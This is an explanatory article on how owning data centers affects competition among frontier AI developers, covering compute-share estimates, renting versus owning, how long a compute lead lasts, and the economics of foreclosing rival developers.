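# Vertical integration of AI compute and models, and what it means for safety competition

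## What does it mean for one company to own both the data centers and the models?

A company is vertically integrated when it owns successive stages of production, as an oil company does when it runs wells, refineries and filling stations. In artificial intelligence (AI), the two stages that matter most are compute and models. Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialized chips in large data centers, that developers use to train and run AI systems. A model is the trained system, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Five American companies, known as hyperscalers, own most of the world's compute: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Some of them are also frontier developers, meaning that they build models near the highest capability of the day, and some own shares in younger frontier developers that rent their chips.

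Economists have long studied how vertical integration affects prices and rivals. In AI, it also raises concerns about safety. Many of the people who build the most capable models think the technology could be dangerous, and how carefully they build it may depend on how hard they are competing and who can afford to compete.

### From the chip to the chatbot

An AI product starts with a chip design. Nvidia designs the chips that supply most of the world's AI compute, while Google and Amazon also design their own, called TPUs and Trainium. A separate company, Taiwan's TSMC, manufactures Nvidia's chips. The economists Głowicka and Málek, in *Digital Empires Reinforced?*, put the cost of a single chip plant above $35 billion. The finished chips go into data centers, which use a lot of electricity. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, enough to power roughly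 1.5 million American homes. Cloud companies rent out the chips in their data centers by the hour or under multi-year contracts. Developers use them to build models, which then go into products such as chatbots and coding tools.

Writing in early 2024, Głowicka and Málek counted the owners of training data as another layer, and estimated that a newcomer needed $350 million to $400 million to develop a model in house. That sum now looks quaint. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. (Epoch AI is a research group that estimates who has how much compute from company disclosures, press reports and analysts' figures.)

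The money buys capacity for research, training and inference. Research involves many experimental training runs of various sizes to find out what works. Training here means the long run that produces a model for release. Inference is running the finished model whenever someone uses it. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and everything else. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

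A developer is always trading off inference, which brings in revenue now, against research, which may pay off later. It can do that only with chips it controls. When Microsoft runs an OpenAI model for Microsoft's own cloud customers, OpenAI probably cannot move those chips to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) discusses this complication because it affects whether to count the compute as Microsoft's or OpenAI's.

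### Degrees of integration

Google is the most complete example. It designs its TPUs, owns the data centers that hold them, rents out part of the capacity through Google Cloud, and owns Google DeepMind, the lab that builds the Gemini models. It uses Gemini in Google Search and other products. Google still relies on the chip company Broadcom to supply the TPUs, and it buys many Nvidia chips. A company can also start with models and move into chips. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's first chip.

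Amazon has a looser tie to Anthropic, through a minority stake and a supply contract. In the filing for its November 2026 stock market listing, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, in shares that generally carry no vote, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Amazon had invested $18 billion by then. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). This is a compute commitment, a long contract that obliges a developer to pay for capacity whether or not it needs it.

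Anthropic also depends on cloud companies for sales. Cloud marketplaces, where Amazon and others resell Claude to their own customers, brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Amazon and Google also rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell competing AI.

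Microsoft is similarly both an investor in OpenAI and its largest compute supplier. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial commentary by capefearadvisors, calculates that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft. The two companies renegotiated their deal in April 2026. OpenAI also rents compute from Oracle and from CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI chips.

When a developer simply rents compute, its only tie to the data center's owner is a contract. Anthropic added CoreWeave as a supplier in 2026, and CoreWeave has no frontier model of its own to favor. SpaceX is unusual because it builds frontier models on compute it owns and also leases compute to a direct competitor. It took over the developer xAI (now SpaceXAI), and it leases its entire Colossus 1 data center in Memphis to Anthropic. Epoch AI's list of record-size data centers shows SpaceXAI as the owner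 of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as the user.

Some of the newest deals are hard to place on this scale. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one in which a company created for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom has agreed to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. Google has made a comparable promise about the rent on the data centers that will house the systems. Google also designs the chips, owns about a seventh of Anthropic, and builds a rival model.

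### Who owns the compute

Adding up different chips requires a common unit, and Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't account for memory, bandwidth or software quality, and Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training.

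Epoch AI estimates that by this measure the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, with almost 4 million of them from TPUs. Meta held about a tenth. Chinese companies together held just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American owners, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

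These numbers are estimates because there is no public register of chips. Nvidia tells investors that around half of its data center revenue comes from its largest cloud customers. Financial analysts have estimated each customer's share, with Microsoft's the largest at about a fifth of Nvidia's data center sales. Epoch AI starts from those shares, adjusts them to fit Nvidia's disclosures and each company's capital spending, and runs simulations to get a range. It counts all TPUs as Google's and all Trainium chips as Amazon's. It treats the company that controls the compute as its owner, though outside investors or a data center builder may hold part of the legal title.

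Epoch AI originally estimated that the hyperscalers' share had risen from about 60% to about two-thirds. Epoch AI (2026) later found that it had mistakenly left about a million H100-equivalents of Oracle's chips in the "Other" category. Removing them cut the world total by around 5%, which by itself would raise a two-thirds share to about 70%. The upward trend remained after the correction. The estimated share is probably accurate to within several percentage points, so conclusions should not depend on whether it is 67% or 71%.

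### Who uses it

A company that owns compute may not use all of it for frontier models. Hyperscalers rent chips to customers, supply their own AI labs, and run the systems that rank search results, posts and advertisements. Epoch AI does not know which of these uses takes the most compute, but in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) it estimated how much compute five frontier developers had available in December 2025.

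| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented from Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company |
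| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Own data centers |

Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI rented, but Google's lab, DeepMind, may have had less compute available than OpenAI did.

Much of the DeepMind figure is guesswork. Epoch AI starts with about 5 million H100-equivalents owned and assumes that about 69% were running, which leaves 3.4 million. Google's chief financial officer has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. Epoch AI then assumes that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half (businesses paying to use Gemini) and 57% of the internal half. That makes 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46 of the running fleet, or about 1.58 million. The 35% and 57% are informed guesses, and DeepMind's share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds of the fleet. This is why the range in the table is so wide.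 Meta's figure is similarly uncertain, since roughly half of its chips seem to serve the recommendation systems behind its feeds and ads.

OpenAI's number is much better supported. The company disclosed its power capacity for three consecutive years, and Epoch AI converted the gigawatts into chips using the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gave 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million in the table. Anthropic's number rests mainly on a memo to investors from OpenAI, which is a competitor and not a neutral source. The memo put Anthropic at about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but Anthropic's reported spending on cloud compute in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or a late surge in capacity could explain the mismatch, and Epoch AI has widened the range to allow for error.

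The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025 if chips take a quarter to install, or 12 million if they take two quarters. The five account for a little under 40% of the first total and about half of the second, so a large share of compute was used for something else in either case. A hyperscaler can decide internally to move some of the compute it uses or rents out for other purposes to its own lab, though it gives up advertising or rental revenue, while a developer that rents has to find a seller.

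These figures are a year old, and the capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The 71% figure runs only to the end of 2025 because the data for early 2026 were not final. Newer evidence suggests that developers that rent their compute are gaining ground. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, and OpenAI planned to spend some $50 billion on compute in 2026. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to half of Google's TPU stock at the end of 2025. Some TPUs now go to outside buyers and leasing companies, so they can no longer all be credited to Google, and the next ownership estimates will be harder to make.

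### What safety has to do with it

Safety competition is rivalry in which developers can gain or lose by being safe. Suppose a developer holds a model back for two months to test it. If customers, investors or governments reward that care, competitors have a reason to match it, which creates a race to the top. If the developer only loses customers to whoever released first, every developer has a reason to test less, and the result is a race to the bottom.

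Owning compute could strengthen or weaken competition on safety. Companies that own their chips may feel more or less pressure to hurry than companies that rent them. Ownership also affects entry, because a developer that puts safety first has little influence on the frontier if it cannot get the compute to stay there, or if its supplier is also its competitor. If a few companies held most of the chips, regulators would have fewer but larger companies to oversee.

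## Is owning data centers a lasting advantage?

Those effects all depend on the advantage lasting. If a developer without data centers can rent enough computing power to catch up within a year, it doesn't much matter who owned the chips first.

Economists who studied the question early expected ownership to matter a lot. In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argued that tight control of complementary assets would probably leave the AI market dominated by a few companies, with newcomers in subordinate roles. Complementary assets are whatever a company needs besides the invention itself to make money from it, such as factories, a sales network or, in AI, compute. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Korinek and Vipra pointed out that training a model costs the same however many people use it, so the largest developer can spread that cost over the most users.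 They saw fierce competition at the time but thought economies of scale could push the market toward concentration.

Those predictions have half come true. The hyperscalers' share of the world's chips has grown, but the newcomers don't look subordinate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in September 2026, with 166 points. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind it, and GPT-5.6 Sol was four points behind it. OpenAI and Anthropic made all three models on chips that other companies own.

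### Why a large fleet is hard to match

The most obvious obstacle to owning data centers is money. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) puts the hyperscalers' capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion, part of it for leases and power contracts that bring capacity only later. This strains even the hyperscalers, whose capital spending now takes up most of their operating profits, according to Epoch AI. A newcomer can't raise that much, so it has to rent.

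Electricity is the next constraint. OpenAI's internal forecast has its capacity reaching "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, more than five times what it had at the end of 2025. Few sites can supply that much power, and a site's grid connection outlasts the chips in it. Using the server wattages in Epoch AI's documentation, a megawatt runs about 690 H100s, or enough of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to match about 1,210 H100s. So the owner of a powered site can get about 75% more compute by replacing H100s with GB200s. A company without a site has to find power first, which takes longer than installing the chips. CoreWeave needed about three months between delivery and first revenue in early 2025, and weeks by the end of that year.

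Google and Amazon also save money by designing their own chips, though their cloud customers get some of the benefit. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic paid less than the market rate for compute in 2024, partly because it rented TPUs and Trainium chips. Cheap chips aren't necessarily energy-efficient, which matters if a developer is short of power. Amazon's Trainium2 delivers about 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with nearly 980 for the other chips Anthropic uses.

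The strongest argument for ownership is that compute also speeds up research. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. Running that many experiments in parallel should turn up better methods sooner. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* makes the historical version of this argument. Around 1990, Jeffrey Elman proposed using neural networks to predict the next piece of text, long before anyone had the computers to build a chatbot that way. Many other essential ideas also existed well before anyone could test them properly. On this view, algorithms are "downstream of compute", and whoever has the most chips will eventually have the best algorithms.

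Compute may become a bigger advantage as AI systems do more of the research. The evaluator METR found that Anthropic's capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration (discussed in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month. Because these agents run on chips, a company with twice the compute could have something like twice the research staff if agents replace enough human researchers.

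### Getting the same result from less compute

The case against a lasting advantage starts with a disclosure by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion) to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Developers normally keep the size of their training runs secret, and outsiders had generally guessed higher. Kaplan's explanation is that most of the recent growth in capabilities came from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, model designs and data that let a developer reach the same capability with less computation.

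Many companies could rent enough compute for a training run of 10^26 operations. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, the run takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 100,000 H100s for a month. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, it would cost $140 million to $210 million. Anthropic's entire fleet at the end of 2025 could have done it in two and a half days.

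This needs two qualifications. First, "most" leaves room for exceptions. In a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov noted that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more. (The figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trying tasks and getting scored, so that stage doesn't account for any extra operations.) Second, the final run is a small part of what a fleet does. Choosing that run takes many experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to algorithms, but lists compute for experiments among the things algorithmic progress needs.

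Kaplan's comparisons show how far a model can improve without better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, because o3 had been through much more reinforcement learning. The two companies measure loss on different data, so losses are only really comparable within one company.

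Reinforcement learning also takes compute. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by using a smaller model and putting more of the effort into the later stage of training, but Epoch AI's researchers wrote at the time that this probably wouldn't happen again with GPT-6. Pretraining has since picked up again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a trend to 13 OpenAI models tested on text from the company's own codebase, and found that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. Other measures of capability didn't speed up nearly as much. Bigger runs or better algorithms could explain the change, and the loss figures alone can't separate the two.

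If algorithms matter this much, the developer with the best ones may not be the one with the most chips. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. Anthropic can't see its rivals' training data, but its position near the top of the ECI, with less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, gives the claim some support.

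### How fast followers catch up

A lead in capability also loses its market value quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test at 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did it for four hundredths of a cent. The cost falls fastest at first, by around 66% in a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that whoever reaches a level first can charge a premium until competitors arrive.

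Some of that decline may be subsidy, as a reader of the article pointed out, since investors are covering large losses at AI companies. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower rate, five- to tenfold a year, and attributes about threefold of that to more efficient algorithms. Either rate is bad for a company that relies on income from last year's model. It is less clearly bad for a company that owns chips, which can run next year's model too. Cheaper AI has so far increased demand for it, and chip rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 while the cost of reaching any given score fell sharply.

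Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are close behind the best closed ones. Since January 2026 they have trailed by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI, and the gap in hacking skills is six to seven months. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese developer Moonshot released a model that rivaled Anthropic's and OpenAI's on key benchmarks.

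Industry analysts at SemiAnalysis think the gap between the leading AI developer and its rivals widens and narrows in cycles. One developer finds something new, such as training models to reason at length, and pulls ahead. The others work out how it was done and start to catch up. They can speed this up with distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Some of the followers have little compute, which weakens the case for ownership. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, makes GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that is six to seven months behind in hacking.

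### How long a twofold lead lasts

Suppose one developer has twice as much compute as a rival, which is about the gap between Anthropic and SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, and the rival's fleet triples every year. The rival will have as much compute as the leader has today in ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63 years, or 7.6 months. If the leader stops buying chips, its lead is gone by then. If the leader also triples its fleet every year, it always has twice the compute but is never more than 7.6 months ahead.

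The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. New capacity has grown more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the 7.6 months become nine.

Algorithms change the answer a good deal. This estimate assumes that training methods improve as fast as the threefold yearly gain in *The Price of Progress*, which is a rough assumption because that study measured the cost of running models. A developer's capability depends on its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, so if a rival's fleet and methods both triple each year, the product grows ninefold. The estimate also assumes that a discovery takes six months to spread.

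| Who has the better methods | Time for the rival to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|
| Nobody; methods never improve | 7.6 months |
| Nobody; both improve together | 3.8 months |
| The compute leader, by six months | 6.8 months |
| The rival, by six months | 0.8 months |

For the rival in the third row, 3^t × 3^(t − 0.5) must equal 2, where t is in years, so t = 0.57. In the last row, the second exponent is t + 0.5, so t is only 0.07, or about three and a half weeks. A six-month lead in methods equals a factor of √3, or 1.7, which cancels most of a twofold lead in chips.

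For a tenfold gap in compute, the same arithmetic predicts a delay of about 13 months if everyone shares methods, and about 16 if methods take six months to spread. The open-weight developers are only four to seven months behind. Some of the mismatch is probably an artifact, because a developer's total spending includes serving its customers, which doesn't improve the next model, and a follower may do better on benchmarks than in actual use. But distillation must account for some of it, since copying a result takes much less compute than finding it. Compute therefore seems to give a shorter lead than a simple model predicts.

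However, a follower can't distill a model that nobody has built yet, and can't easily distill one that its developer keeps for internal use. Compute therefore matters more for reaching a capability first than for reaching it at all. The value of a four- or seven-month lead depends on what a developer can do in that time. If AI research is accelerating, as METR's assessment suggests, a lead of the same length now represents more progress than it used to.

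### Owning compute and having it

That calculation depends on the compute a developer can use, whether or not the developer owns it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI owned very little compute but used about as much as Google DeepMind, whose parent company owned the most in the world.

In a company that owns both data centers and an AI lab, the lab competes for chips with every other division that makes money from them. Google, for example, expects just over half of its machine-learning compute to go to its cloud business in 2026. OpenAI also offers search and sells ads, but on a far smaller scale than Google.

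Renting has also become easier. Neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips, have emerged alongside the hyperscalers. OpenAI added Google as a supplier in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Companies that own data centers also rent from others. Since late 2025, Meta has signed large deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Google now rents capacity from SpaceX. This makes it hard to divide the industry into companies with compute and companies without it.

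The owner also carries the risk that its chips lose value. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 systems and finds that performance per chip improves about 1.6-fold a year, so a two-year-old chip does about 40% of the work of a new one. A one-year rental of an H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024, so anyone who bought chips at the 2023 peak expecting to rent them at 2023 prices did badly. Prices rose in 2026. How well chips hold their value depends on how scarce compute is, so the evidence on depreciation varies with the year it was collected.

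Renters don't escape the risk entirely, because the biggest developers get their capacity through compute commitments that run for years. A five-year commitment is in many ways like ownership. The developer controls the chips, pays for them even if demand disappears, and is protected if prices rise. But it also pays the supplier's profit margin and has no say over what happens when the contract ends.

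### When the spare compute runs out

Renting works for OpenAI and Anthropic partly because they can still take over a lot of compute from other users. Together they used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Even after accounting for the other three leading developers, much of the world's compute probably went to recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, image generators, robotics and other uses. Rapidly growing developers can outbid many of those users. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 shows that they can even outbid a rival lab.

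Epoch AI illustrates how quickly this could end. If the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year, as OpenAI did through 2025, while the world's stock triples, their share grows by a third each year. It would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five.

More recent numbers shorten this timeline. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold over the year. With that figure and the same fourfold growth for the two developers, they reach 80% in a little over three years, around the start of 2029. OpenAI has been tripling its spending each year while chips become about 30% more cost-effective, which also gives roughly fourfold growth. If all five leading developers were growing that fast, they would reach the limit sooner, but there's little evidence about how quickly the labs inside Google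 and Meta are growing.

After that, frontier developers can only grow as fast as the industry makes chips. Keeping up fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Spending on AI is already close to 1% of the world's output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically. Otherwise growth in frontier compute has to slow, though it wouldn't stop, because even flat spending keeps adding chips for years and the chips keep improving.

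Ownership could start to matter more at that point. A developer that rents can currently grow by taking capacity from users who value it less. Once those users are mostly gone, the remaining capacity belongs to companies with their own frontier labs or is tied up in contracts with other developers. Every chip a hyperscaler then rents to OpenAI or Anthropic is one its own lab could have used. Part of this shortage is already here, since chip demand still exceeds supply as of November 2026, according to Epoch AI. The price increase early in 2026 probably came mainly from heavy buying by OpenAI and Anthropic.

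The squeeze may be less severe than the projection implies. No one has sustained these growth rates for five years. Demand for AI could fall short of expectations, leaving the industry with too many chips, as often happens to buyers of scarce equipment. Better algorithms could also let developers do more with the chips they have, though the experience of 2026 suggests they would find new uses for the freed capacity.

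### Conditions for a lasting advantage

Owning data centers gives a lasting advantage when compute is so scarce that money alone can't secure it. Compute wasn't that scarce in 2025, when two companies that own almost no data centers could quadruple their compute. It is closer to that point now, and could reach it by the end of the decade if frontier developers keep growing faster than chip production.

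Even when compute is scarce, the owner of data centers has a lasting advantage only if it meets three other conditions. It has to give the chips to its own lab even when tenants would pay more for them, and Google's plans for 2026 don't appear to do that. It has to keep buying chips, because a twofold lead disappears in under eight months if it stops. And the extra compute has to produce discoveries that competitors can't copy within a few months. Evidence from open-weight models suggests that competitors usually can, at least when the models they are copying are on public sale. A developer that kept its best models private and used them for its own research would be harder to catch. Its lead in compute could then reinforce itself, because the chips would run the AI researchers that find the next improvement.

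Long contracts reduce the difference between owning and renting data centers. A developer with five years of guaranteed capacity can get through a shortage about as well as an owner can, but it becomes vulnerable when the contract comes up for renewal. Several of the largest contracts run into the 2030s.

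## When does a compute owner gain by squeezing a rival developer?

A contract renewal threatens a developer only if its supplier has some reason not to sell. A supplier normally wants the sale, but when Google rents chips to Anthropic, it is supplying a competitor of Gemini, and it would gain some of the customers Anthropic lost. Economists call it foreclosure when a company denies or worsens a rival's access to an input or to customers so that the rival competes less well. The compute owner also loses sales by doing this, so foreclosure is profitable only under certain conditions.

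### Two markups are worse than one

Integration can make everyone better off, including customers. Suppose one company has a monopoly on compute and another has a monopoly on chatbots. Each unit of chatbot service takes one unit of compute, which costs 20 to supply, and the chatbot company has no other costs. At a price of P, customers buy Q = 100 − P units.

The chatbot company pays w for each unit of compute and earns (100 − Q − w) × Q, so it maximizes its profit by selling Q = (100 − w)/2 units. Knowing this, the compute company sets w to maximize its own profit, (w − 20) × (100 − w)/2. That gives w = 60, and the chatbot company sells 20 units at a price of 80. If the two merge, the combined company earns (80 − Q) × Q, so it sells 40 units at a price of 60.

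| | Price | Units sold | Compute profit | Chatbot profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate monopolists | 80 | 20 | 800 | 400 | 200 |
| One integrated company | 60 | 40 | 1,600 in total | | 800 |

Economists call the problem double marginalization. Each separate company adds a markup and ignores the sales this costs the other.

The two companies could also avoid the double markup without merging. The compute company could sell at cost, 20 a unit, and charge a fixed fee of between 800 and 1,200, which would leave both at least as well off as before. Compute commitments have a somewhat similar effect. Once a developer has committed to pay for a block of capacity, using another hour of it costs almost nothing, so the developer has little reason to hold back sales. Amazon and Anthropic can therefore get some of the benefit of integration by contract.

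### Can an owner take its profit twice?

For much of the twentieth century, American courts worried that a monopolist in one market would use that monopoly to take over the next. Scholars associated with the University of Chicago attacked this idea from the 1950s on. *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) summarizes their argument. To illustrate it with the numbers above, suppose many chatbot companies compete so hard that they sell at cost. The compute monopolist charges them 60, they charge customers 60, and the monopolist earns 1,600. That is the most anyone can earn from this market, so the monopolist gains nothing by launching its own chatbot and driving the others out. It should even welcome a better chatbot from another company, because it can then charge more for compute.

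The argument assumes that the owner has a monopoly, can charge the full monopoly price and can stick to it. Each assumption can fail.

In papers from 1983 and 1987, Steven Salop and David Scheffman studied companies that raise their rivals' costs. A company that sells below cost to drive out a rival loses money now and hopes to earn it back later. Raising a rival's costs can be profitable immediately, because the rival has to charge more or sell less even if it stays in the market. The tactic is profitable if it raises the market price by more than it raises the company's own average cost.

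Janusz Ordover, Garth Saloner and Steven Salop showed in 1990 how this could work without a monopoly. In an AI version of their model, two compute suppliers compete to sell to two chatbot makers. One supplier merges with one chatbot maker and stops selling to the other, leaving it with a single supplier. That supplier raises its price, chatbots get more expensive, and the merged company gains. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) credits the three economists with showing that foreclosure can be profitable even when the input isn't strictly essential. Critics replied that the merged company would want to start selling again as soon as the other supplier raised its price, so it needs some way to commit to not selling. The compute market looks more like this model than like a monopoly. If Google stopped supplying Anthropic during a shortage, Amazon and the neoclouds could charge Anthropic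 more.

Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole, also in 1990, dropped the assumption that a monopolist can stick to its price. Suppose a compute monopolist supplies two chatbot companies under secret contracts. Its profit is highest when they sell 40 units in total. But once it has a deal with one, it can earn more by selling extra compute to the other, at the first one's expense. Both buyers expect this and refuse to pay the full price. In the standard version of the model, each sells 26.7 units, the price falls to 46.7, and total profit falls from 1,600 to about 1,420. The owner can recover the lost profit by buying one chatbot company and refusing to supply the other, or by signing an exclusive contract with one of them.

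A rival can also threaten the owner's original business. Barnett, who is mostly sympathetic to the Chicago view, accepts the American government's case against Microsoft as an example. Netscape's web browser might have reduced the importance of Windows. Microsoft included its own browser with Windows for free and used near-exclusive deals to keep Netscape out of the main distribution channels. The case didn't depend on Microsoft profiting from browsers. A frontier developer could similarly threaten a cloud company by building data centers and selling the spare capacity.

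### The foreclosure condition

The basic trade-off fits in one line. Suppose an owner withholds the compute a rival would have used to serve one customer. It loses the margin it would have earned on that compute, m. With some probability D, the customer switches to the owner's own product, and the owner earns a margin M. Withholding pays if

D × M > m.

If the owner's margin is 50 on the customer and 30 on the compute, withholding compute is profitable only if D is more than 30/50, or 60%. D is lower when customers give up on AI or go to a third developer, or when the rival finds compute somewhere else. If the rival can replace half of the compute it lost, D can't be higher than 50%, and withholding loses money at these margins.

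This calculation assumes that the withheld chip sits idle if the customer doesn't switch. In a shortage, the owner could rent it to another tenant instead. Suppose that tenant would pay enough to give the owner a margin of 25. The owner then earns 50 if the customer switches and 25 if not, compared with 30 from renting to the rival. Withholding pays if 50D + 25(1 − D) > 30, so the shortage lowers the break-even value of D from 60% to 20%.

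Owning part of the rival makes squeezing it less profitable, because the owner shares in the rival's losses. If the rival would have earned a margin of 40 on the customer, an owner with a 14% stake loses another 5.6. A claim on the rival's revenue is an even stronger deterrent. If the customer would have paid the rival 100 and the owner is entitled to 20% of that, withholding compute costs the owner 20 on top of the lost compute margin.

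| What happens to the chip if the customer doesn't switch | Owner's financial interest in the rival | Share of customers who must switch |
|---|---|---|
| Sits idle | None | 60% |
| Sits idle | 14% of shares | 71% |
| Sits idle | 20% of revenue | 100% |
| Another tenant takes it | None | 20% |
| Another tenant takes it | 14% of shares | 42% |

Google's position with Anthropic is closest to the last row, since chips are scarce and Google owns about 14% of Anthropic. Besanson puts Anthropic's share of the market for business access to models in April 2026 at 32%, OpenAI's at 25% and Google's at 20%. If Anthropic's lost customers went to the other developers in proportion to those shares, Google would get 20/68 of them, or 29%. To gain from a squeeze, Google would need 42% with its current stake, or 20% if it owned no shares. The margins are invented, so this can't establish what Google would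 do, but it suggests that Google's stake is large enough to affect whether a squeeze would be profitable. Amazon has less to gain from a squeeze, because its own models aren't among the three leaders.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how cloud companies that invest in AI developers gain both when the developer's valuation rises and when the developer spends the investment on their cloud services. A cloud company that weakens a developer it has invested in therefore reduces both gains.

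The condition leaves out some things that favor a squeeze. Weakening a rival lets the owner charge its existing customers more. If the owner withholds research compute, the rival may not lose any customers this year, but its next model may be delayed, which could be worth more to the owner than taking customers now. However, other tenants will notice, and a cloud company known for starving competitors of compute would lose customers who might one day compete with it.

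### Ways to squeeze

A compute owner can usually squeeze a rival without refusing to sell to it. The best evidence on the other methods comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which in January 2024 ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google to hand over internal documents about their partnerships. The FTC's staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), doesn't judge whether anyone broke the law, and the agency redacted many of the names.

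The simplest way for an owner to squeeze a rival is to charge it so much for compute that it can't match the price of the owner's own product. This is called a margin squeeze, and it is a familiar complaint in telephone markets. But the FTC found that some partners got discounts much larger than the advertised ones. Companies outside these partnerships were at a disadvantage. One cloud company wrote that a few large customers with steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of its scarce chips.

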